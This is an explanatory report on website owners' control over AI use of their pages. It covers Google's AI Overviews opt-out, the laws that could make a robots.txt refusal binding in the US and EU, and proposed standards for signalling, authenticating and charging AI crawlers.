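Eleven weeks is a short time, and the study could have missed owners who excluded only one section of a site. But owners have acted quickly before. In a sample of prominent sites that now block GPTBot, about half did so within 60 days of OpenAI's announcement. Another limitation is that the studied sites appeared in American results, though Liu found no sign of early exits among 54 British sites that had blocked AI crawlers and might have had access to the setting from June.

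### What a citation is worth

Perhaps the owners stayed because they find the deal acceptable. A citation puts a site's name and link above the ordinary results, so an owner who refuses training crawlers could still reasonably want to be cited.

Google's AI features can send a site clicks worth having. One site that opted out, presumably Zyppy, estimated that they had been sending it 21% of its clicks, according to *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026). The site may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings while opted out, which would reduce the loss. But Zyppy's readers work in search marketing, so they may follow links in AI answers more than other people do.

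Google reportedly also pays some publishers for material used in AI answers. Liu cites press reports from September 2026 that the program is open by invitation to roughly a hundred publishers, so it can't explain why thousands of others stayed.

Many owners of small sites have probably never looked at the setting, so their staying is weak evidence of what they think of the deal. But Liu also examined 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written their own rule against Google-Extended. Their owners pay attention to AI controls, and they didn't leave in detectable numbers either.

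However, publishers that are still complaining don't seem to have accepted AI Overviews. The French groups took their complaint to Brussels two months after the setting became available, and Penske and Chegg appealed after losing in court. They might think AI Overviews harm them and still have good reason not to leave.

### Two gardening sites

If an owner opts out, the overview on leaf curl would still appear, but it would draw on someone else's article. *Search generative AI control*, Google's help page for the setting, says that content from other sites will still be available and "may appear similar to yours".

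Suppose only two sites, A and B, explain leaf curl. The numbers below are invented but roughly match the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Without an overview, each site gets 30 visits from every 100 searches. With an overview, each gets 16 visits through its ordinary listing, and the overview's links bring 4 more, shared by the sites it cites. Google can write an overview only if it can use at least one of the two sites.

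| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | A gets 18, B gets 18 | A gets 20, B gets 16 |
| A leaves | A gets 16, B gets 20 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

By leaving, A loses two visits if B stays but gains ten if B leaves too. Both sites would do best if both left, and neither would then want to go back. Because the possible gain is five times the loss, A should leave if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that B will leave.

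Leaving looks fairly attractive when there are only two sites, but a third site that never leaves changes the result. Google can then always write the overview, so if A and B both leave, they get 16 visits each instead of 30. Whatever B does, A loses one or two visits per 100 searches by leaving.

Real searches look much more like the second case. Dozens of sites can explain leaf curl, and some, such as a seed company that mainly wants people to see its name, may be glad to appear in an overview. Refusal changed little in Liu's data. Among searches whose overview had cited a site that blocked Google-Extended, 96.6% still produced an overview at the next capture after the setting opened.

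This explains why publishers would complain about AI Overviews and stay in them, which acceptance doesn't. Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, two competition researchers, argued before the CMA's order that an opt-out would be ineffective, partly because publishers depend so heavily on search traffic. So far publishers have behaved as they predicted. (Davies worked at Google as an engineer until 2022.)

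The argument is weaker for a publisher whose work nobody else can supply. If a newspaper has an exclusive investigation, Google can't easily replace it as a source until other outlets have rewritten the story. The newspaper could negotiate payment by threatening to opt out, as the CMA hopes publishers will. A publisher that negotiates a good deal would never need to opt out, so the setting could be valuable even if few publishers use it. Publishers acting together would have a stronger threat, because they could remove many of the substitutes at once.

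### Waiting for the numbers

A simpler reason publishers gave for not moving was that, until December, they couldn't see how many visits they would lose. Google had added reports on AI features to Search Console in June, but these showed only how often a site appeared, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026).

In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying, "Everyone is holding off." Dicker expected the click data to arrive just before Black Friday, when few publishers that earn money from shopping would want to experiment. The Economist Group had not tested the opt-out either and said it wanted to make more "data-driven" decisions.

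Lack of data can't be the whole explanation. Zyppy collected its own data by switching the setting on for four weeks and then off again. A large publisher would risk more money with such a test, but it could limit the test to one section of its site.

Google added clicks and click-through rates to the reports on 1 December, two days before the British deadline (Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, did not find this for most of the sites in a small, unrepresentative check. All of those sites appeared in AI features more often than before, but click-through rates fell for most of them. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR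 Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports that in an early check of ten sites, the combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half that of web search.

These findings can all be correct. Google's statement counts every site equally, so thousands of tiny sites with a few chance clicks could make up much of the half that did better, while a combined rate depends mostly on the sites that appear most often.

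The new data seem unlikely to persuade many owners to leave. Suppose Search Console shows that the gardening site appeared in AI features 1,000 times last month and 20 people clicked. By leaving, the owner would lose at most 20 visits, since some of those people might use the ordinary listing instead. The report can't show how many more people would have visited if there had been no overview, and one owner can't get those visits back by leaving anyway. The data therefore mostly measure how many visits an owner would lose by opting out. An owner who would lose almost none may decide to leave on principle, or to avoid being misquoted.

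If missing data was what held publishers back, exits should start to appear in the first months of 2027.

### One switch for everything

The setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, so a newspaper can't appear in AI Overviews while keeping its articles out of AI Mode's longer conversations. Several publishers had asked the CMA for separate controls, partly because they feared that the prominence of AI Overviews would force them to accept the other AI features too. Google replied that people move between AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that the two increasingly work as one.

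The CMA agreed with Google on this. It thought more controls might be too complicated for publishers to use well, and it had seen no evidence that they were necessary. It may have to reconsider if many publishers say they would have refused only one of the two features.

Opting out may also affect whether news publishers appear in Top Stories, the row of current articles in Google's results, which Google sometimes places inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells news-tracking tools, looked at trending-news results with a Top Stories row and found the row inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American results and 17.46% of the British ones. No result had both an embedded row and a separate one. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks opting out will probably remove a publisher from the embedded row, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means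 Now*.

Google hasn't confirmed this or addressed it on its help page, and NewzDash published no sample sizes. But if Shehata is right, a newspaper that opts out would lose up to about one in six of its chances to appear in Top Stories, a feature that existed long before AI Overviews. On breaking news, it could lose far more than the one or two visits in the gardening example.

An owner can currently exclude a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory from Google's AI answers. The page-level control due in March 2027 would let a newspaper withhold its investigations and leave its weather pages in. Liu suggests a test based on this control. If owners begin to withhold single pages, they probably disliked having to exclude so much at once more than they disliked opting out at all.

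### Does staying now count as consent?

The new setting meets Simmons's conditions for consent by silence much better than the old controls did. A publisher no longer loses its snippet by objecting, so the penalty that made silence such poor evidence of consent has largely gone. There is no deadline for objecting, and an owner who opts out can return by changing the setting back, as Zyppy did. Liu concludes that these sites' presence in AI Overviews now reflects a choice and not only a condition Google imposed.

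That seems right for large publishers with staff who follow such things, but the choice is narrow. In Simmons's example, a board member who objects might get the meeting moved back to Thursday. A publisher that objects to AI Overviews can only withdraw its own content, and the overviews continue without it. Its decision to stay shows that it prefers being cited to being left out, not that it agreed to the overviews or to supplying them for free.

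Other site owners may still not know about the setting. The default is "Include", and changing it requires opening Search Console, which the owner of the gardening site may never have done. Some publishers asked the CMA to make Google notify owners directly, but the CMA required only clear public information. A writer who publishes on someone else's platform generally can't change the setting, because whoever runs the site controls it.

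DMG Media had asked the CMA for an opt-in, under which Google would need a publisher's express consent before using its content in AI services. It compared this to the consent that publishers must get from readers under European data-protection law. The CMA kept the opt-out, although an opt-in would have excluded by default any publisher unaware of the choice.

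## Does the law make a website's refusal binding?

The British competition order requires Google to honour a site's refusal, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI, Perplexity or any other company. A refusal can bind every AI company only if copyright, contract or computer-crime law backs it. In the European Union, a refusal that software can read generally makes it unlawful to copy a page for commercial AI training. In the United States, robots.txt has almost no legal force on its own. Neither the EU nor the United States has a settled rule against fetching an open page to answer one user's question.

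### A sign on the lawn

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other online publications, used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, not to crawl its sites. It alleges that GPTBot's activity still spiked on some of them, according to Courthouse News. Its suit against OpenAI relied partly on section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress passed the section in 1998 with protections such as film encryption in mind.

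Had this argument succeeded, publishers could have claimed large damages. The minimum award under section 1201 is $200 for each act of circumvention, so if every page a bot fetched counted as one act, fetching 10,000 pages would cost at least $2 million. OpenAI might have owed that even if its later use of the pages was fair use.

Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access only if a visitor has to apply information, a process or a treatment to get in, as with a password. Stein wrote that a crawler can reach a page "without taking any affirmative step other than impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" (MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI*, 2025). He also refused to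 let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice and about changes OpenAI had made to GPTBot (Stein, *Opinion & Order*, 2025).

Stein is one trial judge, and plaintiffs in several other cases were making the same argument, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025). But the wording of the statute is a serious obstacle for them, and so is the robots.txt standard, which states that its rules don't authorise access.

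A site that uses a real barrier would have a stronger section 1201 claim than Ziff Davis's. If its server rejected every request from GPTBot, OpenAI would have to do something to get in, even if it only lied about its identity by sending the request under a browser's name. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of roughly this.

Ziff Davis lost on section 1201, but Stein let it pursue other claims, including one for contributory copyright infringement. A refusal can also help a site owner in an ordinary copyright case, because it undermines any claim that the owner gave permission by staying silent. Google won part of *Field v. Google* with that argument.

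### Refusal and fair use

A refusal doesn't help much against a fair use defence. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked to use Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". Its publisher refused, and the group released its parody anyway. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that the refusal did not weigh against fair use. Courts look mainly at what the copier used the work for, how much it took and what this did to the market for the original.

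For an answer written from a retrieved page, the main issue is therefore whether the answer copies the page's expression and replaces the page. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the snippets in Google Books were fair use, partly because readers could not assemble them into a useful substitute for a book. Meltwater, a news-monitoring service, lost its fair use defence over extracts that its customers read instead of the articles. An AI answer gives the reader more than a Google Books snippet but usually copies less wording than Meltwater did.

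In November 2025 a New York judge let a group of publishers pursue a claim that the Canadian AI company Cohere infringed their copyright with close summaries of their articles. The judge decided only that the claim could go ahead, not whether such summaries are fair use.

Copyright doesn't protect facts. An answer engine may tell the gardener that uneven watering makes tomato leaves curl, no matter who discovered it, as long as it doesn't copy how the gardening site explained it.

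### Pages that anyone can open

Some site owners have tried computer-crime law instead. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" and lets victims sue. hiQ, a small company that predicted which employees might quit, collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop and tried to block its bots.

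The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022. It thought the Act probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can see without a password. If a lawyer's letter to one company couldn't make that company's visits unauthorised, a line in robots.txt almost certainly can't.

hiQ still lost in the end. In November 2022 a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted as a LinkedIn customer, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it.

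Crawlers usually don't agree to a site's terms, and terms linked only at the bottom of a page bind visitors only if they knew about them, or should have, and kept using the site. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company's software queried a database every day and received the terms with each reply. A federal appeals court compared the company to someone who takes apples from a roadside stand and sees the price only on leaving. That person might not owe anything on the first day, but can't keep taking apples every day and claim not to know the price. An AI company is in a similar position if a site's lawyers have sent it the terms. But a company that crawls millions of sites has probably read very few of their terms.

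Even a valid contract may not help, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that amount to complaints about copying. Genius, a lyrics website, sued Google for showing lyrics in search results that Genius said came from its pages in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the appeals court in New York rejected its claim in 2022 because copyright law overrode it. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on the same ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Some other American appeals courts are more willing to enforce contracts against copying.

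European law leaves more room for contracts. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the special right for databases protected Ryanair's flight data, the database directive did not stop the airline from using its terms to restrict how a price-comparison site used the data. But that site had ticked a box to accept the terms.

### An agent in the customer's account

Unlike LinkedIn's public profiles, an Amazon account requires a password. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer who has logged in. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to give the assistant a name that would let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March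 2026, but the appeals court soon put it on hold.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that Amazon's claims under the federal Act and its Californian counterpart would probably fail because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). This was the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the Act.

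The way Comet works seems to have mattered. The assistant takes screenshots in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The customer's own computer, rather than Perplexity's servers, contacts Amazon. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on an AI company's servers and logs in from there, because the company's own computers would be contacting the store.

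The ruling is also only a prediction, based on the evidence so far, about who will win, and it concerns only computer-access law. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service. That seems plausible for shops, since customers accept the terms when they open an account, and the shop can close the account if they break them. A newspaper could do the same to a subscriber whose agent reads behind its paywall, but not to someone reading a free page without an account.

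### Where "no" cancels a permission

EU copyright law can make a refusal binding. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find things like patterns and trends. An owner can cancel that permission by reserving the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. After that, copying for commercial mining needs a licence. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate permission that owners can't cancel.

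The German photographer Robert Kneschke has tested both articles in court. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit that built a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo site. The site's terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated downloading and scraping. A Hamburg court dismissed the suit in September 2024 because LAION was doing research, but suggested that a plain-language ban might count as machine-readable, according to Law360.

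The appeals court also ruled for LAION, on 10 December 2025, but was stricter about what counts as a valid ban. According to heise online's *AI Training*, it held that owners can't opt out of research use, and that a reservation against commercial use has to be machine-readable, which the site's prose ban was not. Anyone who mines a page with a valid reservation has to prove that they complied with it. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that Kneschke's case is now before the German Federal Court of Justice.

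Other national courts have differed on what form a refusal must take. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*, an Amsterdam court in 2024 required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process, while a Danish court in 2025 accepted a ban in a web page's data policy. Neither case involved AI training.

A crawler in 2021 could follow robots.txt but would have struggled with a page of legal prose. A language model can now read that prose, so the standard for a valid refusal may loosen as the software improves. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, takes this view in a November 2026 opinion. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to opt out of training, and thinks terms of service could also work if current crawlers reliably understand them.

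The EU's AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that the crawlers they use to gather training data will read and follow robots.txt. The code encourages signatories that run search engines to make sure opting out of training doesn't harm a site's place in the index.

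The code is voluntary, however. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission enforces the Act, so if a company ignored a publisher's refusal, the publisher would still have to bring its own copyright case. To do that, it needs to know that the company copied its pages. Model makers must publish a summary of their training data, but it has to name only the scraped websites that supplied the most data, so the small gardening site probably won't be listed.

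EU copyright law also may not cover copying done on servers in Texas. Under a recital in the AI Act, the duty to respect reservations applies wherever the training happens, but recitals explain a law and don't create duties by themselves.

Owners have some protection even without a reservation. A Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised. The court held that Article 4 didn't cover the memorised copies because storing the lyrics in the model served no further analysis, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

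Data-protection law may give refusals some force. In the summer of 2026, the European Data Protection Board published guidelines on scraping for generative AI. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects that the guidelines turn robots.txt into a legal barrier. Zyte sells scraping tools, so such a barrier could hurt its business. But data-protection law protects the people a page describes, so it doesn't protect an article about leaf curl.

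### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Szpunar's opinion comes from the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, and it mainly concerns AI-generated answers. The Hungarian publisher Like Company runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Someone later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and reported that critics feared for the dolphins, but neither detail was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

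Like Company sued under Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which gives press publishers control over online services' use of their publications. The right doesn't cover links or "very short extracts". A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. Advocate General Szpunar published his advice on 3 November 2026, and the judges are still deliberating. They often follow such advice but don't have to.

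Szpunar would have the Court leave the training questions unanswered, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He does say that training is generally allowed under Article 4. On answers, the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release, sets out two ways in which a chatbot could infringe:

- It gets the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall.
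- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

A chatbot's provider is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

The right covers only journalistic publications, so suppose the gardening site were a magazine. If an answer listed heat and uneven watering as causes of leaf curl, it would only be repeating facts. If it followed the article's explanation step by step in barely altered sentences, it might infringe. Either answer could save the gardener a visit, so the right would cover only part of the publisher's loss. The answer in Like Company's own example probably doesn't infringe. The details Gemini invented, such as the pool, can't have helped Like Company's claim, because they weren't copied from its article.

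Szpunar does help publishers on consent, by rejecting Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open implicitly licenses chatbots to reuse them. Germany's highest civil court accepted a similar argument in 2010, when it held that an artist who put pictures online without blocking search engines had consented to thumbnails in image search. Szpunar's view would stop companies from extending that reasoning to AI answers based on press articles.

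But he doesn't give robots.txt the same role for answers as for training. A publisher could object to a close retelling without having refused, and refusing wouldn't stop a chatbot from repeating the facts. It is also unclear whether ignoring robots.txt would count as unlawful access. A paywall is clearly an effective barrier, but robots.txt looks much more like Stein's sign on the lawn because a bot can ignore it.

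In *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026), copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais calls the opinion thoughtful. He notes that the European Copyright Society, in its advice on the Budapest court's questions, urged the Court not to draw broad conclusions from an uncertain factual record. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found.

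Schrepel's objection matters most for how much the right helps publishers. A publisher that depends on Google's traffic may license its articles for nothing, in which case the right will have changed little. On 19 November Szpunar gave a second opinion, on a Belgian law that makes online services negotiate with publishers. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks countries may supervise such talks and make services hand over the data needed to work out a price, as long as publishers remain free to refuse or to allow the use for free.

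The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| What the company does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Copies pages for training | Depends on fair use, and a refusal adds little | A machine-readable refusal blocks commercial copying but not research |
| Indexes pages for search | A refusal undermines a claim of implied permission, but fair use may still apply | A refusal undermines a claim of implied consent, at least in Germany |
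| Fetches an open page for a user | Ignoring robots.txt probably breaks no access law | Unclear whether ignoring robots.txt makes access unlawful |
| Acts inside a user's account | Probably no breach of computer-access law if it works through the user's browser, but the site's terms may apply | The site's terms may bind whoever accepted them |
| Writes an answer from a page | Facts are free, and close copying depends on fair use | Facts are free, and a close retelling of a press article may infringe if the Court follows Szpunar |

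## What could replace the exchange?

Nobody has yet built a system that pays an ordinary website when an AI company uses its pages to answer a question. Large publishers sell licences, and engineers have designed ways for any site to state its terms, check which company is requesting a page and charge for it. But the big AI companies have agreed on only one part of this, a shared rule that lets sites refuse to have their pages used for training. That rule does little about the answers that reduce visits to websites.

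The main schemes had got this far by early December 2026:

| Scheme | What it would let a site do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training opt-out | Refuse AI training at several companies with one rule | Four companies back it, and Microsoft starts on 1 February 2027 |
| AI Preferences | Answer separately on training, AI answers and search | Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), without agreement |
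| Content Signals | Much the same, in Cloudflare's wording | On millions of domains, but no crawler operator had promised to obey by late July |
| Really Simple Licensing | Publish a licence, with a price if wanted | Published in September 2025 with publishers' backing |
| terms.txt | Set terms and prices by page and purpose | One researcher's prototype |
| Web Bot Auth | Check which company sent a bot | IETF draft |
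| Pay per crawl | Charge a bot for each page | Cloudflare's private test, since July 2025 |
| Licensing deals | Get paid under a private contract | In force, mostly for large publishers |

### Refusing a use instead of a bot

A robots.txt rule names a bot rather than a use of the content, so site owners have to keep track of every new bot. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, now recommends thirteen techniques to publishers who want to refuse data mining, according to its tracking page *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

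In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to let sites state directly which uses of their content they accept. The group planned to finish by September, but when it asked for final comments on its drafts that month, it got objections to the whole approach. According to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the objectors pointed out that AI is a technique rather than a purpose, so refusing "AI" is a bit like refusing to let anyone process a page with the Python programming language. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, even when they show only links, so a site that refused AI outright might have accidentally refused ordinary search.

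The group started again from purposes. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, now define three:

- AI training means using a page to change the learned numbers inside a generative model.
- AI use means giving a page to such a model as input, unless the user supplied the page directly.
- Search means selecting pages and directing people to them. The results must link to the original page, any excerpt must help people judge whether the page is relevant, and summaries don't count.

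The definition of search comes close to putting the old exchange of content for visits in writing. An owner who allowed search but not AI use would be asking every company at once to show snippets and links without AI answers.

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, add these preferences to robots.txt with a new kind of line. The gardening site's file might look like this:

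```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /catalogue/ train-ai=y
```

A crawler that finds no group under its own name follows this one. It may fetch everything outside /drafts/, and it records a preference for each page it fetches. The leaf curl article gets a no to training, a no to AI use and a yes to search. A page in the seed catalogue gets a yes to training and no preference on the other two, because only the longest matching line counts. To keep the catalogue out of AI answers too, the owner would have to repeat the no to AI use in the last line. The drafts let each company decide what to do when a site has expressed no preference.

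Where search and training overlap, permission for search takes priority over a refusal of training. A search company may therefore still use the leaf curl article to train the model that ranks its results, provided it uses that model only for search.

New preferences don't apply to copies of pages that a crawler has already made. A crawler may keep its copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, and a change takes effect for a page only after the crawler has reread the file and fetched that page again. Even then, Keller and Thomson write, the crawler's operator "has a choice whether to follow those preferences".

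They also warn that the text does not reflect agreement in the group, and the argument over AI use is the hardest to settle. According to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), two participants argued that the category is critical because bots that fetch pages for AI answers are replacing search traffic, which hurts small publishers badly. They also worried that garbled answers such as "Frankenstein recipes" could damage publishers' reputations. Another participant replied that publishers would be trying to control what people do with published information, which goes against how the open web works.

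The group also hasn't decided whether a user who pastes a link to a page has supplied the page "directly". If so, a newspaper that refused AI use would still have no say when someone gives ChatGPT a link and asks for a summary.

Libraries and universities worried instead that cautious institutions would treat every refusal as binding on research and archiving. Some participants wanted the text to list accepted reasons for setting a preference aside, while others said that writing exceptions is not the IETF's role. The September draft contains no such list.

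### Agreement on the easy part

The shared training opt-out, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October, uses the group's definition of training and leaves out the disputed categories. Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, wrote the draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. According to the IETF's page for it, the draft has no formal standing. Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone can submit such a draft and that people submit more than 1,000 a year. But Cooper thinks this one may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides, because the four largest search and AI companies back it.

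Cooper also points out that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire search market, could have used the group's search definition to give sites a simple way to allow search but refuse training, and didn't. Google will go somewhat beyond the draft. Rijo reports that at Google the rule will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages.

The rule also uses robots.txt beyond its intended purpose. About a week before Google backed the rule, Gary Illyes of Google explained in a video that the file covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). Illyes is also one of the two people drafting the IETF extension that would change this.

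In September 2025, without waiting for the IETF, Cloudflare added Content Signals to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. The signals have three labels, for search, for training and for "ai-input", meaning use in AI answers. Cloudflare's explanatory text begins "As a condition of accessing this website, you agree", presumably to give the signals some contractual force. A more recent sample from Cloudflare also reserves the site owner's rights under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, which could give a refusal of training legal weight in Europe.

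More than 3.8 million domains were using the managed file when Cloudflare introduced the signals, according to Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare gives creators new tool to control use of their content*. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* doubted whether Google or anyone else would comply. By late July 2026, still no crawler operator had committed to honouring the signals, according to Lumar's *Content Signals*, documentation from a company that audits websites. News publishers seem to have noticed, since IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* finds the signals on only 21 of 502 publishers' sites.

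Cloudflare's standard Content Signals line allows search and disallows training but leaves ai-input blank. Most sites that publish Content Signals have therefore expressed no preference about the use most likely to reduce their visits. Cloudflare is testing a fourth field that partly addresses this. Its middle setting, "reference", lets a bot index a page, quote from it and link to it.

Two other schemes add prices. Really Simple Licensing comes from a non-profit whose founders include a co-creator of RSS, the format behind news feeds and podcasts. A publisher adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence, which can allow free use, require credit, or set a fee per crawl or per answer. Yahoo and Medium backed it from the start. Chowdhury's terms.txt puts a price list in a separate file. The sample file lets search crawlers and AI agents read a site's articles for free and sets a price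 of $0.002 a page for training crawlers.

### Publishers tried this in 2006

The World Association of Newspapers and other publishers' groups announced the Automated Content Access Protocol at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2006. It extended robots.txt so that publishers could set conditions on the use of their pages instead of only allowing or blocking crawlers. The first version was ready in November 2007. The following March, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said it didn't fit the way Google's systems worked. No major search engine used it. Exalead, a small French search engine, promised to adopt it but later left public search.

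Google could safely ignore the protocol because a publisher that insisted on it had to either leave Google's results and lose its readers or stay on Google's terms.

European law now gives legal effect to machine-readable refusals of commercial AI training, so a company that ignores one risks a lawsuit there. Engineers from AI companies are helping to write the new vocabulary, although Cooper notes that OpenAI has contributed very little. Sites can also now block bots at the network level with a click, and they lose little by blocking most AI companies, which send them few readers.

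Google is again the exception, because a site still can't block Googlebot without leaving the search results. The new Search Console switch lets owners opt out of AI Overviews but not set a condition for staying in. The companies have accepted a common rule for training, where they can replace one site's text with another's, but the use that competes with publishers for readers is still in dispute. On that issue, publishers are not in a much better position than in 2008.

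### Proving which company sent a bot

A site gains little by stating terms if it can't tell which bots are visiting, and so far any bot can give a false name. Web Bot Auth addresses this problem with digital signatures, which also let a browser check that a bank's website is real.

1. An AI company creates two linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website.
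2. Before each request, its bot uses the secret key to compute a signature from details of the request, such as the site it is contacting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The bot sends the request with the signature and the address of the company's website.
4. The receiving server fetches the public key from that address, which it needs to do only once, and checks the signature against it.

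If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds the company's secret key. An impostor claiming to be from OpenAI would fail because the signature wouldn't match the key on OpenAI's site. Chowdhury's version also signs the exact page requested and a number that works only once, so nobody can copy a valid request and send it again.

An IETF working group adopted Web Bot Auth on 1 September 2026, but it is still a draft. It covers only identity. The gardening site can use a signature to confirm which company sent a request, but not to learn whether the company will train on the page, use it to answer one person's question, or do both.

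terms.txt adds a signed statement of purpose to the request. The server compares this with its price list and sends the page, asks for payment or refuses, and it gives the bot a signed receipt for every page it delivers. Chowdhury is careful about how much this achieves. Before delivery, the server can enforce its terms. Afterwards, it can only look for evidence that the company broke them, for instance if a bot that declared "search" never sends a reader. What a model learns from a page it received lawfully is a matter for contracts.

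The bigger weakness is that bots don't have to sign their requests. xAI's fetcher already presents itself as an ordinary browser, and people's browsers don't sign requests either, so an unsigned request might come from a reader or a scraper. A site could require signatures on its most valuable pages, but human readers would then need another way in, such as a login. Chowdhury argues that signing should bring advantages, such as access to paid pages. That would attract companies that want a good relationship with publishers, but probably not the ones publishers most want to stop.

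### What should a fetch cost?

Web servers send a numbered code with every reply, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. Code 402, "Payment Required", has been in the web's specifications since the 1990s, but for most of that time hardly anyone used it. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, a private test that began in July 2025, uses it to charge AI crawlers. The owner of a site chooses to allow, charge or block each known AI crawler. A crawler that must pay gets code 402 and a price instead of the page. If it repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it on to the site.

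What price would make up for lost readers? In the browser-extension experiment, the site at the top of Google's ordinary results got about 23 clicks per 100 searches without an AI Overview and 12 with one. An AI answer therefore cost it about 0.11 of a visit. If a visit is worth two cents to the gardening site and the company fetches the page anew for every answer, the break-even price is

0.11 visits × $0.02 = $0.0022 per fetch

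or about a fifth of a cent. A chatbot that keeps the person off Google altogether could cost the site all 23 clicks, and the price would then be about twice as high. These are minimum prices, since they only put the site back where it was.

The calculation breaks down when a company answers many people from one stored copy, as several do. The break-even price per fetch then becomes

visits lost per answer × income per visit × answers per fetch

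Suppose that 100 people a day ask an assistant about the leaf curl page. Using the storage times that Chen and colleagues measured:

| How the company handles the page | Answers per fetch | Break-even price per fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches it for every answer | 1 | $0.0022 |
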